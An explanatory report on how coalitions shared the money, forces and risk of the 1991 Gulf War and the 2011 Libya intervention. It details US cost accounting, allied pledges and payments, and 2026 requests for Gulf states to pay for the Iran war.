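# Who Paid and Who Fought: Sharing the Cost and Risk of Military Coalitions from the 1991 Gulf War to Libya in 2011

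## Two wars and the ways a coalition can divide the bill

Burden-sharing is how partners in a joint operation divide the money, forces and danger it requires. States that fight together rarely split these evenly, and they often quarrel afterwards about whether the split was fair. Two coalitions, twenty years apart, divided the cost in different ways. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and other governments covered most of the extra cost. In 2011 a group of NATO members and Arab states bombed the forces of Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, and each state paid for whatever it sent.

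### The war over Kuwait, 1990–1991

Saddam Hussein's Iraq invaded Kuwait, its small, oil-rich neighbour, on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council, which can authorise the use of force, demanded Iraq's withdrawal the same day in Resolution 660 and imposed a trade embargo four days later in Resolution 661. The embargo also hurt Iraq's trading partners, including Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which became known as the frontline states and later received aid for their losses.

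Meanwhile the United States sent troops to Saudi Arabia to deter a further Iraqi attack. A very large coalition formed around this deployment, Operation Desert Shield. Weitsman (2010), in *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, attributes its breadth to alarm at the invasion and to President George H. W. Bush's personal diplomacy. By her count, 38 countries, including the United States, sent nearly 800,000 troops. About 540,000 were American, 50,000 Saudi and 45,000 British.

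On 29 November, *Security Council resolution 678 (1990)* authorised the states working with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means", the diplomatic phrase for war, unless Iraq complied by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The resolution also asked all states to give "appropriate support" to the effort, but specified no sums or forces.

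Iraq stayed in Kuwait, and in January the coalition began Operation Desert Storm. Mueller (2015) briefly describes the campaign for comparison in *Precision and Purpose*, a study of the Libyan air war for the research organisation RAND. After five weeks of bombing, the coalition launched a ground offensive, and most of the surviving Iraqi forces collapsed or fled. A ceasefire followed after four days of ground combat.

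### The war in Libya, 2011

Protests against Qaddafi, who had ruled for 41 years, broke out in the eastern city of Benghazi in mid-February 2011, shortly after uprisings had toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. Within days rebels held much of the country. Qaddafi sent troops, mercenaries and aircraft against them, and on 22 February he threatened on television to "cleanse Libya house-to-house". The Security Council responded on 26 February with Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, a travel ban and a freeze on the regime's assets. His army kept advancing, and by 14 March it was closing on Benghazi. By then the Arab League had, for the first time, asked for military action against one of its own members.

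The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March. The resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), authorises "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, bans flights over the country and excludes a foreign occupation force of any form. Because of that exclusion, outsiders would fight from the air and sea throughout the war and leave the ground fighting to Libyans. Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The German ambassador warned of "great risks" and told the Council that Germany would send no forces.

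French aircraft struck first, on 19 March, hitting Qaddafi's troops outside Benghazi. Within hours the United States had fired more than a hundred cruise missiles at his air defences. Twelve countries took part in this opening phase, Operation Odyssey Dawn, but the United States flew the vast majority of the strike sorties, which are flights by single aircraft sent to attack or find ground targets, whether or not they release a weapon. President Barack Obama had said early on that the American lead would last roughly a week. It lasted slightly longer, until 31 March, when NATO, then an alliance of 28 North American and European states, took command of the entire air campaign under the name Operation Unified Protector.

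NATO's Operation Unified Protector ran for seven months, to 31 October 2011. In *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector*, Phinney (2014) reports more than 26,500 sorties, including 9,700 ground-attack sorties. The four participants from outside the alliance were Jordan, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. The United States pulled back most of its strike aircraft but kept supplying much of the refuelling and surveillance. The rebels took Tripoli, the capital, in August and went on to defeat the regime. According to Mueller, the coalition spent a few billion dollars on the intervention and lost no lives.

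### Why enforcement invites free-riding

When the Iraqi army left Kuwait, every state with a stronger neighbour became a little safer, because the world had just seen a conquest reversed. Every importer of Gulf oil gained too. The coalition could not limit these benefits to the governments that had helped. A distant country that sent nothing benefited from the restored border as fully as Britain, which sent 45,000 troops. Similarly, a government that wanted the massacre in Benghazi stopped got that result whether or not its own pilots flew.

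So each government has a reason to wait for others to act, and if they all wait, nobody acts. Free-riding means enjoying the result of a common effort while contributing little or nothing to it. It need not be cynical, since a finance minister can honestly believe that six more aircraft will not change the outcome and that their full cost will fall on the minister's own budget. States with the most at stake, such as Saudi Arabia in 1990, cannot risk waiting, and because other governments know this, waiting is even safer for them.

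The UN mandates did little to counter this. In Resolution 1973, the Security Council decided that all states "shall deny permission" to Libyan aircraft to land in, take off from or fly over their territory, and it tightened the asset freeze in equally binding language. But the resolution only "calls upon" member states to assist with the fighting, including by giving permission to fly through their airspace. A government therefore broke an international obligation if it ignored the sanctions, but not if it stayed out of the air campaign.

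Not every absent state was a free rider. Some could not help. Mueller notes that the Baltic states lacked the capabilities for a modern air war. Others doubted that force would work. Brazil's ambassador told the Council that the measures might do more harm than good to the civilians they were meant to protect. Germany is harder to classify. Its ambassador wanted Qaddafi and his associates to hear "that their time is over", so the German government shared at least part of the aim but declined to share the work. Whether that was free-riding or an honest disagreement about means depends on how sincere the stated objection was, which a voting record cannot show.

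### Four ways to divide the bill

The simplest arrangement is for every state to pay for its own forces. NATO's phrase for this is "costs lie where they fall", and in its own example, the nation that provides a fighter jet bears the cost. General Stéphane Abrial, then one of the alliance's two top commanders, used Libya to explain the rule to Canadian parliamentarians. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that all 28 members had agreed on the need to intervene, that each then decided for itself what to send, and that NATO has no fund as such to pay for an operation. Members do contribute to common budgets under a formula based on national income, but these pay for things like headquarters staff and jointly owned equipment.

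Under this rule, nobody has to negotiate a total, but only countries that volunteer have to pay, so the rule rewards abstaining, which a coalition wants to discourage. This affected the 2011 coalition, when a financial crisis was straining defence budgets across Europe. Mueller concludes that the cost rule, as much as the politics of the war, clearly played a part in several countries' decisions to stay out.

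A coalition can also have outsiders pay the state that fights. In 1991, foreign governments gave the United States about $54 billion for the Gulf War. The American government estimated its incremental cost, meaning spending that would not have occurred without the operation, at about $61 billion. This arrangement lets rich states contribute when they cannot or will not send troops, provided that they keep their promises.

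A coalition's leader can also make side payments, which are money, debt relief or other favours given to a state so that it joins. The usual example from 1990 is Egypt, which sent troops and was forgiven its $7 billion debt to the United States. *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Conahan 1991), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, lists that forgiveness among the related costs of the war. In 1990 and 1991 the United States was also collecting money from other governments. Payments were more one-sided in the Iraq war that began in 2003, where Weitsman writes that the United States had to pay its partners for their continued participation.

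The remaining method is assessment, in which members owe fixed shares whether or not they support the operation. The UN funds peacekeeping this way. As UN Peacekeeping's *How we are funded* explains, Article 17 of the UN Charter legally obliges every member state to pay its share. The shares depend largely on national wealth, with a surcharge for the five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

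For the first half of 2026, the United Nations (2026) charged its members about $38.1 million for the observer force on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria. The formula starts from each state's ordinary rate. Germany, a rich country without a permanent seat, pays its ordinary rate of 5.692%. Brazil gets 80% off, and the poorest members get 90% off, which leaves Tuvalu owing $38. The five permanent members make up the difference, each paying about 19% more than its ordinary rate. This raises the United States' share from 22% to just over 26%, or $9.96 million, and the five members' combined share to about 62%.

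Assessment also separates paying for a mission from sending troops to it. Governments volunteer soldiers and pay their wages, and the UN reimburses those governments at a standard rate of $1,428 per soldier per month. In principle, this prevents free-riding better than the other three methods, because a member that sends no troops still owes its share.

In practice, members can still decline to pay despite their legal duty to do so. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the United States, from which the UN expected $1.3 billion for peacekeeping in 2025–2026, had told it to expect $682 million, including $85 million for a mission in Haiti outside the original budget. A UN official expected the cuts to send home 13,000 to 14,000 soldiers and police. By 2026 the gap had grown to about $2.07 billion on a budget of $5.26 billion, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace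 Operations Gone Broke*, which blames the two largest contributors for not paying in full and on time. When dues fail to arrive, the UN delays its reimbursements, so the mostly poorer countries that sent the soldiers end up lending it the money.

Assessed contributions did not pay for the fighting in either the Gulf War or the Libyan war. In both cases the Council authorised willing governments to act instead of raising its own force, so those governments had to find the money however they could.

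### Money, combat forces, enablers and exposure

Money is only part of what a state puts into a war. Four kinds of contribution are worth separating, because a state can give a lot of one and none of another.

Money is the easiest contribution to count and transfer. In-kind support, meaning fuel, transport, bases or equipment given instead of cash, can mostly be counted the same way, because a government that supplies jet fuel saves its partner the price of the fuel. But the accounting is rougher than it looks. Conahan told Congress that American officials had valued Saudi fuel at the average price the Pentagon was paying for jet fuel in September 1990, without knowing what the Saudi government had paid.

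Soldiers sent to fight may die, and no payment from other states can make up for that loss. The danger varies enormously with the kind of war, so two states that both sent forces may have taken very unequal risks. Coalition ground troops in 1991 were at risk even from their own side, and Weitsman notes that American fire killed as many British soldiers in that war as the enemy did. Pilots over Libya faced a much weaker opponent from the air, and all of them survived.

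Enablers are the supporting capabilities, such as refuelling, surveillance and targeting, that strike aircraft need to work effectively. They belong in a separate category because they are scarce and a coalition cannot buy them in the middle of a crisis. NATO's members owned thousands of fighters in 2011, and fewer than a hundred were taking part early in the Libya operation. But American officials told the RAND researchers that the main constraint was surveillance capacity, and above all people trained to pick targets. More money would not have fixed this quickly because, as Phinney explains, few countries can collect intelligence, analyse it, share it over secure networks and turn it into target material precise enough to spare civilians.

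Exposure to retaliation is the danger that the enemy will hit back at a state's territory or citizens, or at people elsewhere whom it cares about. This danger can be large even when the contribution costs little, since a state that lends an airfield may become a target. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, Hungary, which had just joined the alliance, offered its airspace and airfields but worried that Yugoslavia would take revenge on its ethnic Hungarian minority. Unlike the other contributions, exposure may not be a state's choice. Saudi Arabia shared a border with Iraqi-occupied Kuwait and would have been vulnerable to attack whatever it paid or sent.

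The ranking of contributors to a coalition can change depending on what is measured. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States supplied about two-thirds of the coalition's troops and flew 85% of its sorties, while foreign payments covered most of its incremental cost. In Libya in 2011, it flew only 27% of the sorties, by Mueller's figures, but provided most of the aerial refuelling that the other countries' sorties depended on.

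## What counts as the cost of a war

Even counting only money, the allies' share of the Gulf War's cost depends on how that cost is measured. Foreign governments pledged about $54 billion, which an American official in 1991 could accurately have described to Congress as about half the cost of the war or nearly all of it.

### Total cost, incremental cost and funding requirement

In July 1991 Conahan testified for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the total cost to the United States was above $100 billion. Total cost covers everything a government commits to an operation, including forces it would have maintained anyway. About $50 billion was the ordinary expense of paying, equipping and maintaining the American force. Up to $10 billion was related costs, chiefly Egypt's forgiven debt, and about $61 billion was incremental cost. These parts add up to as much as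 $121 billion, so Conahan's figure was cautious. By May 1992 GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* (1992) reported that the total "could be over $120 billion".

The $50 billion is the least certain of the three figures. Six months earlier, GAO's *Cost and Financing of Operation Desert Shield* (1991) had used a baseline of $100 billion, on the assumption that the force would stay in the Gulf for the whole fiscal year without fighting. Total cost therefore depends heavily on how much ordinary upkeep an auditor charges to the operation.

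A 1990 budget law defined incremental cost. GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* (September 1991) illustrates the rule with pay. Danger pay and the wages of reservists called to active duty count, but a regular soldier's salary does not, because the government would have paid it in peacetime.

Applying the rule meant estimating what the forces would have done if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. *Cost Estimates for Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Johnson 1991) describes how the services made this estimate. The Navy assumed that its ships normally spent about 45 days a quarter at sea and charged the extra days to the operation. The Army and Air Force tagged every activity connected with the Gulf, then had to subtract whatever they had saved by cancelling exercises elsewhere. The accounting systems were poor at this. GAO found that one command had reported $1.5 billion of expenses for the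 last three months of 1990 and put about $1 billion of it under "Special Activities", a category its budget officials could not explain.

The funding requirement is the new money that a government must actually find, whether from its allies or its taxpayers. It is lower than incremental cost because some losses never produce a bill. Conahan's example was a B-52 bomber that the Air Force lost and would not replace. The figures in GAO's September report show how $61.1 billion of incremental cost became the $49.6 billion requirement in his testimony:

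| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 61.1 |
| Fuel, transport and other goods that allies gave in kind | −5.8 |
| Present value of long-term benefits for personnel | −3.9 |
| Lost equipment and used munitions that the Pentagon did not plan to replace | −1.2 |
| Money that the Pentagon moved from other programmes | −1.0 |
| Costs of other government agencies | +0.4 |
| Funding requirement, August 1990 to September 1992 | 49.6 |

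Only some of these subtractions were real savings. The Pentagon avoided buying the fuel that Saudi Arabia gave it. But the benefits would still have to be paid to veterans over decades, and the $1 billion from other programmes was American money already spent on the war.

### The allies' share

Pledges of $54 billion equaled about 89% of the incremental cost. Conahan described the same pledges as about half of the total cost, but if the total was $121 billion, they were closer to 45%.

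Only cash counts toward the $49.6 billion funding requirement, because the requirement already excludes gifts in kind, such as free fuel. Conahan expected cash to reach $48.4 billion, or about 98% of the requirement. Comparing the full $54 billion, which includes gifts in kind, with the requirement would count those gifts twice and show a surplus of more than $4 billion that did not exist.

Congress needed the funding requirement to decide how much money to appropriate, but it is a poor measure of whether the allies paid a fair share. If the Air Force chooses not to replace a bomber, the requirement falls and the allies seem to have paid for more of the war, even though they have given nothing extra.

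### Pricing gifts without invoices

The $5.8 billion for gifts in kind was largely an estimate. By the end of September 1991 the Pentagon had recorded about $5.6 billion of such gifts. GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), an audit of foreign contributions, found that $3.9 billion of this, or 70%, rested solely on estimates. Most of it came from Saudi Arabia. Staff at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used local suppliers' prices, prices from earlier American contracts or standard American rates in place of Saudi bills.

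The staff used a September 1990 price of $1.08 a gallon for jet fuel and applied it to diesel and motor fuel too. They valued a day's rations at $16, on the word of the Saudi government's food contractor. Where American units occupied Saudi buildings, the staff used their own judgement to set rates for water, electricity and telephone calls, and had no way to check them.

US Transportation Command valued donated flights and sailings using the donor's figures if it had them. Japan could supply its contract prices, but the command had to estimate the value of Kuwait's transport. Germany gave vehicles and equipment, some from the former East German army. German officials had no manufacturing cost or market price for these items, so they estimated a value and marked it down for age and condition. American records then overstated the value of some of the German trucks and tractors by about $44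 million, an error the Pentagon corrected after GAO pointed it out.

The fuel price was probably too high for much of the period. Reischauer (1991), director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the House Budget Committee that oil had averaged about $12 a barrel above its expected price from late August to mid-December 1990. By late February it had fallen to about $18, roughly where it would have been without the invasion. A fixed September price would overvalue fuel delivered after oil prices dropped.

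An error in valuing the donated fuel barely changes the allies' overall share, because the fuel counts towards both the cost and the contributions. If it was worth $1 billion less, the allies pledged $53 billion towards a cost of $60 billion, which is still about 88%. The funding requirement would not change. The valuation matters far more when measuring how much Saudi Arabia itself contributed.

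### The $800 million "profit"

In February 1991 Richard Darman, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), expected the war to add at least $15 billion to the deficit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *War Will Boost Deficit by More Than $15 Billion, Darman Says* (1991). By November the press was reporting a gain, as in the energy newsletter MEES's *US Stands to Make $800mn Profit from Gulf War Contributions* (1991).

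According to GAO's September report, foreign governments had committed $48.3 billion in cash, and OMB estimated the funding requirement at $47.5 billion. If every government paid in full, almost $800 million would be left over. But OMB's estimate covered only fiscal years 1991 and 1992, and fiscal year 1991 began in October 1990. Congress had already voted $2.1 billion of taxpayers' money for August and September 1990. Including that money brings the total to the $49.6 billion in the table, which is $1.3 billion more than foreign governments had committed.

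Another GAO finding, that the $47.5 billion was itself too high, gave the charge better support. The Military Airlift Command billed the other services at its regular rates even though it was receiving free fuel, and it kept charging for fixed costs it had already recovered. Marines were recovering crates of munitions opened but never used. The services had ordered supplies for a 90-day war and were now cancelling orders. Officials at the units GAO visited also thought that returning equipment might need less repair than the $4.4 billion maintenance estimate assumed. GAO advised Congress to hold back $482 million for munitions and $2.5 billion for maintenance until the need was clear. GAO later recorded that Congress provided both sums that December as the Pentagon had requested.

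OMB kept to a figure of about $61 billion. The disagreement was partly about definitions, since the law required OMB to report incremental cost, which includes donated fuel and lost bombers. OMB also argued that bringing the forces home, repairing worn equipment and paying long-term disability benefits would add large costs later. In May 1991 Conahan (1991), in *Cost of Operation Desert Shield and Desert Storm and Allied Contributions*, saw no evidence against most of the first $43.8 billion but called the remaining $16.2 billion unsupported. The Pentagon had not yet estimated most of the later costs, and its normal budget already included $8.4 billion for major repairs. Conahan also objected to including $1.6 billion for higher fuel prices on unrelated American military activities worldwide.

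Reischauer's testimony gives another reason to doubt the $61 billion. On 27 February, he used the administration's own cost factors to calculate that the war would cost about $45 billion if it ended that day, and about $60 billion if ground combat continued until the end of March and destroyed about 400 American tanks. The fighting stopped on 28 February, yet in April OMB still forecast a cost of $60 billion.

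OMB's position on repairs had some merit, though. By May 1992 the Army had raised its maintenance estimate from $1.7 billion to almost $3.5 billion because early inspections had missed problems. GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* (1993) confirms that the equipment sent home later was in much worse shape than the first arrivals, on which GAO had based its doubts.

GAO's 1992 update allows a fairer test. By then the United States had received $48.1 billion in cash and earned nearly $0.7 billion in interest on it. GAO now put the funding requirement at $54.1 billion, because it included the $3.9 billion of long-term benefits and the $1 billion taken from other programmes. On that basis the allies fell more than $5 billion short. But most of the benefits fell outside the legal definition of incremental cost, which stopped at 1995. Without those benefits, the requirement was a little over $50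 billion and the gap was about $1.5 billion.

Two further adjustments partly offset each other. The operation had left at least $2.6 billion of surplus in the Pentagon's internal supply and transport funds, largely paid for with allied money. The Pentagon was using this surplus to cover its ordinary budget, which was a real gain for American taxpayers. The Army's extra repairs cost about $1.8 billion, cancelling much of that gain. The result is close to break-even, and the records were too poor to show whether the United States made a net gain or a loss.

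The United States may therefore have made a small gain on new money, but it did not profit from the war, since the incremental cost was billions more than everything the allies gave. Johnson similarly concluded in December 1991 that foreign contributions would cover the extra demand on the Pentagon's budget but not the full incremental cost.

*Cost of the 1991 Gulf War*, a later summary by the House Budget Committee's Democratic staff (2006), gives a net cost to the American budget of $2.1 billion after deducting $10.6 billion for gifts in kind and equipment not replaced. GAO's figure for those items was $7 billion, which would make the net cost $5.7 billion.

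### What the figures leave out

None of these totals includes a monetary value for the lives lost. The broadcaster KVIA reports 382 American casualties in the theatre and estimates ranging from 1,500 to 100,000 Iraqi soldiers killed.

Estimates of the war's cost include only part of the cost of caring for veterans. Reischauer estimated that every 1,000 casualties could eventually cost the Department of Veterans Affairs about $14 million a year. The $3.9 billion for long-term benefits included $2.5 billion of pensions payable over a century, and GAO warned that minor changes in the assumptions about interest, inflation and eligibility could alter it significantly. An estimate based on wartime casualties also misses illness that appears years later in soldiers who came home unhurt. In a 2004 report listed in LegiStorm's *GAO Reports by subject "Iraq War (1991)"*, GAO was still disputing the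 Pentagon's conclusions about what the troops had been exposed to.

Embargo losses fell mainly on other countries, so they never entered the American accounts. By May 1991, donors had pledged $16.1 billion to the frontline states and other affected countries and delivered $8.9 billion. This aid was separate from the $54 billion, and the amount donors offered may be far from what the recipients lost. Reischauer estimated that more expensive oil imports were also draining roughly $20 billion a year from the American economy in late 1990. He warned that policies adopted after the war might cost the United States more than the war itself. Keeping one heavy division's equipment on ships near the Gulf, for example, would require about 15 new vessels at roughly $250 million each.

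The largest omission from the $61 billion is the standing force that made the operation possible. Allied cash paid to move, supply and repair an army that American taxpayers had already raised and equipped. Someone who thinks the United States was underpaid will therefore prefer total cost, which includes about $50 billion for that force. But GAO's total includes no such cost for Saudi Arabia, Britain and the other coalition members, which sent roughly a quarter of a million troops they too had been paying and equipping for years. If the peacetime upkeep of the American army counts as a cost of the war, so does the upkeep of their forces, and the allies then paid a larger share than Conahan's "about half".

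## How the money for the Gulf War was raised

American officials raised almost all of the $54 billion from six governments, in two rounds of requests. They made the first in September 1990, when troops were in Saudi Arabia to deter an attack, and the second in January 1991, as the war began. The donors paid nearly all of the money, although they had signed very little that bound them to do so.

### Two rounds of requests

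In early September 1990 President Bush sent two cabinet members abroad to ask for money to help cover the American deployment and to aid the frontline states. Reporters nicknamed these the "tin cup" trips, after a beggar's cup. Secretary of State James Baker flew to Saudi Arabia, where he met King Fahd and the exiled emir of Kuwait. Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady went to Paris, London, Seoul and Tokyo.

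Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, Germany and South Korea pledged $9.7 billion in money and goods to cover August to December 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Pledge 88% of U.S. Gulf Costs for 1990* (1991), that was 88% of the nearly $11.1 billion the United States had spent on the build-up. The three Gulf governments pledged 62% of the cost and the other three almost 26%. By 7 February 1991 the United States had received $7.1 billion of the total pledged.

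The 88% is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Saudi Arabia could hardly have fallen short of its pledge. GAO explains that the Saudi government made an open-ended promise for 1990 without naming a sum. The Pentagon later valued this promise at about $3.3 billion by adding the goods and services supplied through December to the repayments it was still owed.

Fighting would cost far more than keeping troops waiting in the desert, so the United States asked for money again early in 1991. The same six governments promised another $44.8 billion to cover January to March, more than four times their earlier pledges. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait each pledged $13.5 billion of this.

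The new pledges were fixed sums, made when nobody knew how long the war would last. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that another month of ground combat could have added about $15 billion to the cost. If the war had lasted into the summer, the United States would have had to ask the allies for money a third time or pay the difference itself. The allies' share looks so large partly because the war was won quickly.

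The table combines the pledges and receipts that Conahan reported to Congress in July 1991 with GAO's count of receipts the following spring. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Payer | Pledged for 1990 | Pledged for 1991 | Total pledged | Received by 30 July 1991 | Received by April 1992 | Part of the April 1992 figure given in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3.3 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 4.0 |
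| Kuwait | 2.5 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 0.04 |
| Japan | 1.7 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.57 |
| Germany | 1.1 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.22 |
| South Korea | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All payers, including small donors | 9.7 | 44.2 | 54.0 | 46.1 | 53.7 | 5.7 |

In May 1992 the Defense Department announced that allied contributions to the war effort had reached a final total of $53.7 billion, leaving the United States to pay $7.3 billion (MEES, *Allied Contributions to the US War Effort Total $53.7bn*, 1992).

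Most of the shortfalls in the table were not refusals to pay. Germany's total fell after July because the Pentagon lowered its valuation of German equipment. Germany had also made more than $200 million of ammunition available, but the Pentagon turned it down because the war was over and treated the German pledge as met. South Korea still owed $104 million in goods and transport. It had offered more of both, but the Pentagon no longer needed them. Unlike cash, promised ammunition was less useful to the United States after the ceasefire.

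### Why Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid most

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait together gave $32.9 billion, or 61% of everything the United States received. Kuwait paid because Iraq had annexed it, and its government could return only if foreign troops drove the Iraqis out. Saudi Arabia still held all its territory, but Iraqi divisions were across the border and it had far too few troops to be sure of stopping them.

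The crisis also made Saudi Arabia richer for a while. The embargo took Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil off the market, so the price jumped and the Saudis pumped more to fill the gap. The price was about $12 a barrel higher than expected, so every million barrels a day of exports earned an extra $1.3 billion between late August and mid-December 1990. Saudi Arabia was exporting at least six million barrels a day, so the higher price alone brought in roughly $8 billion, more than twice its pledge for 1990.

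That windfall cannot explain the second Saudi pledge, which was four times as large as the first, because oil prices collapsed when the bombing started in January. Kuwait had no oil to sell, because Iraq held its oilfields and retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells. Kuwait's exiled government paid out of the large foreign investments it still controlled.

Saudi Arabia could also contribute by supporting the American forces on its soil. In November 1990 Saudi officials and US Central Command signed an agreement under which the kingdom would provide food, fuel, water, buildings and transport to American forces in and around the country. It also agreed to repay the United States for supplies sent from depots in the United States and for purchases from local firms. The Saudi government supplied $4.0 billion of the $5.7 billion that all donors gave in kind. Much of this was fuel,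 which costs an oil producer less to provide than it costs other donors.

But countries did not make large payments just because they were in danger or had American troops nearby. Bahrain, Qatar and Oman were also close to the fighting and lent facilities to the coalition. GAO lists them among a group of small donors, along with Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway, whose combined contribution to the United States was $29 million. The three Gulf states had much less oil money than Saudi Arabia. The biggest payers in the region had both a lot at stake and the money to pay. Japan and Germany, which were rich but far from the Iraqi army, need a separate explanation.

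### An account that only Congress could open

On 1 October 1990 Public Law 101-403 created the Defense Cooperation Account in the Treasury and let the secretary of defence accept cash, goods and services from any government, organisation or person. All the cash had to go into the account, and withdrawing it required a further act of Congress.

Governments paid by wiring dollars to the account, or by wiring their own currency to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for conversion. Within a day or two, the Pentagon had the Treasury invest the money in short-term American government securities, and the interest went back into the account. In its first year, the account received 60 deposits from foreign governments and earned about $400 million in interest. About 700 individuals also sent cheques, adding $517,000.

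Congress released $1 billion of the foreign money in November 1990 and almost all the rest in two laws on 10 April 1991, six weeks after the ceasefire. The Pentagon therefore had to run the war largely on money it already had and use the foreign money to refill its accounts afterwards. By the end of September it had moved $35.5 billion into its own budget lines. About $24.1 billion of this went to operations and maintenance, $5.8 billion to pay and $5.3 billion to procurement. Another $527 million went to other agencies and to military relief societies, nearly half of it to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

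Requiring these votes kept Congress in control of war spending. If foreign governments had been able to pay the Pentagon directly, a president could have financed a campaign with money Congress had never approved. The rule also gave members a reason to watch the donors, because American taxpayers would have to cover whatever the allies promised but did not deliver.

Congress could follow the donors' payments fairly closely. The Pentagon sent it monthly reports on gifts in kind, and a separate law passed after the war required the White House budget office, OMB, to publish monthly figures for pledges, receipts and costs. GAO had to audit the contributions every year. On 31 July 1991, two weeks after OMB's latest report, Conahan gave the House Ways and Means Committee a country-by-country list that was current to the previous day. Saudi Arabia still owed $4.1 billion and had offered no timetable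 for paying it, while the Pentagon expected Kuwait to pay its remaining $3.5 billion by the end of September.

In a sample of 172 transactions, GAO found that the Pentagon had deposited, invested and transferred the money properly. GAO could not trace what the money was then spent on, because the Pentagon's systems did not reliably separate the costs of the war from ordinary spending. As a result, the Japanese finance ministry could confirm that its contribution had arrived, but not that it had been spent on the war.

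### Why the donors kept their promises

Unlike the Saudi supply agreement, the Japanese and South Korean pledges rested on meetings, press statements and letters, and Conahan knew of no formal written agreement behind them. In January 1991 the South Korean government announced $280 million for the multinational force, "the U.S. in particular". In February its defence minister wrote to the American secretary of defence that the money was only for the United States, but in June its deputy foreign minister wrote that it was for the whole force. Korea gave $30 million of it to Britain, and the Americans accepted this. The confusion over Korea's pledge and a larger misunderstanding over Japan's cut the official total from $54.6 billion to $54 billion, or by about 1%.

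Relying on informal promises did the United States little harm, partly because of timing. The six governments made their promises while they still needed the United States to defend Saudi Arabia, free Kuwait or protect the oil supply. Refusing would have been risky then, and negotiating a contract might have taken months. By the time a donor could have safely backed out, its pledge was public and the United States had already fought the war relying on it.

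Publicity made it embarrassing for countries to break their pledges, but some still paid late. Kuwait missed the September deadline. By the end of that month, it and Saudi Arabia had each paid only $13.9 billion. Both finished paying by the following April, and Kuwait paid slightly more than it had pledged.

Aid to the countries hurt by the embargo offers a rough comparison. By mid-November 1991, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), the allies had delivered 94% of what they had promised the United States. By October, donors had delivered only about 65% of the $16.2 billion promised to these countries. This suggests that donors pay more reliably when they owe the money to a superpower with a single account and a legislature that checks who has paid. But this is far from a clean test, since some of the aid was for projects and loans, which take longer to pay out than cash transfers.

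The Gulf governments may have paid simply because they still wanted American protection. Saddam Hussein remained in power after the ceasefire, and a Saudi king who broke his promise to pay the United States in 1991 might have needed its army again a few years later. Fear of losing that protection would probably have brought in most of the Saudi and Kuwaiti money even without a special account. The account and the monthly reports were more useful for establishing exactly who was late and by how much, which is hard to do when promises are made in contradictory letters.

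### The bill for the Iran war

In 2026 the United States again asked its Middle Eastern allies to pay for a war. It and Israel had started this one without them, by attacking Iran on 28 February. Al Jazeera's *US says Trump ‘interested’ in asking Arab countries to pay for war* contrasts this with 1991, when the United States led a coalition of dozens of countries at the request of Kuwait and several of its neighbours.

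About a month into the war, President Donald Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Trump would be interested in calling on Arab countries to cover the cost, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Trump 'quite interested' in asking Arab allies to pay for war*. Arab News' *US eyes Iranian assets for Gulf allies’ reconstruction, source says* (2026) describes American plans in June to redirect Iranian assets to the Gulf states to repair damage from Iran's attacks.

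A month later Trump told reporters that he wanted reimbursement from those same states for protecting "a very rich portion of the world", The Hitavada's *Trump wants Gulf allies to pay for US security* (2026) reported in mid-July. He named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, days after his party lost control of Congress, he said the protected countries would repay "any and all costs" and explicitly included Israel for the first time.

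By then the Pentagon put the cost up to mid-October at $47.1 billion. Al Jazeera calculated that the $54 billion the allies paid in 1991 was worth $134 billion in today's money, so Trump was asking for about a third of what the earlier donors had paid. Repayment is unlikely for reasons other than the size of the sum.

The composition of the bill has changed, however. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in September that the war had cost the Pentagon about $38 billion up to 1 August. The letter, quoted at length in Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026), leaves out the basic operating costs of the forces, which makes the figure roughly comparable with the incremental cost of 1991. IANS's *Iran war cost US $38 billion* (2026) gives the breakdown:

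| Part of the CBO estimate | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Replacing missiles and other munitions | 21.7 |
| Additional flying hours | 10.4 |
| Higher military fuel costs | 2.7 |
| Equipment lost in battle | 1.9 |
| Other operations | 1.5 |

CBO expected each further month to cost $2 billion to $3 billion. Another two and a half months would bring the total to between $43 billion and $45.5 billion by mid-October, a little below the Pentagon's figure. Part of the difference may be lost equipment, for which the Pentagon wanted more than $6 billion, according to Geo News' *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (2026). Neither estimate includes repairs to the American bases that Iran damaged.

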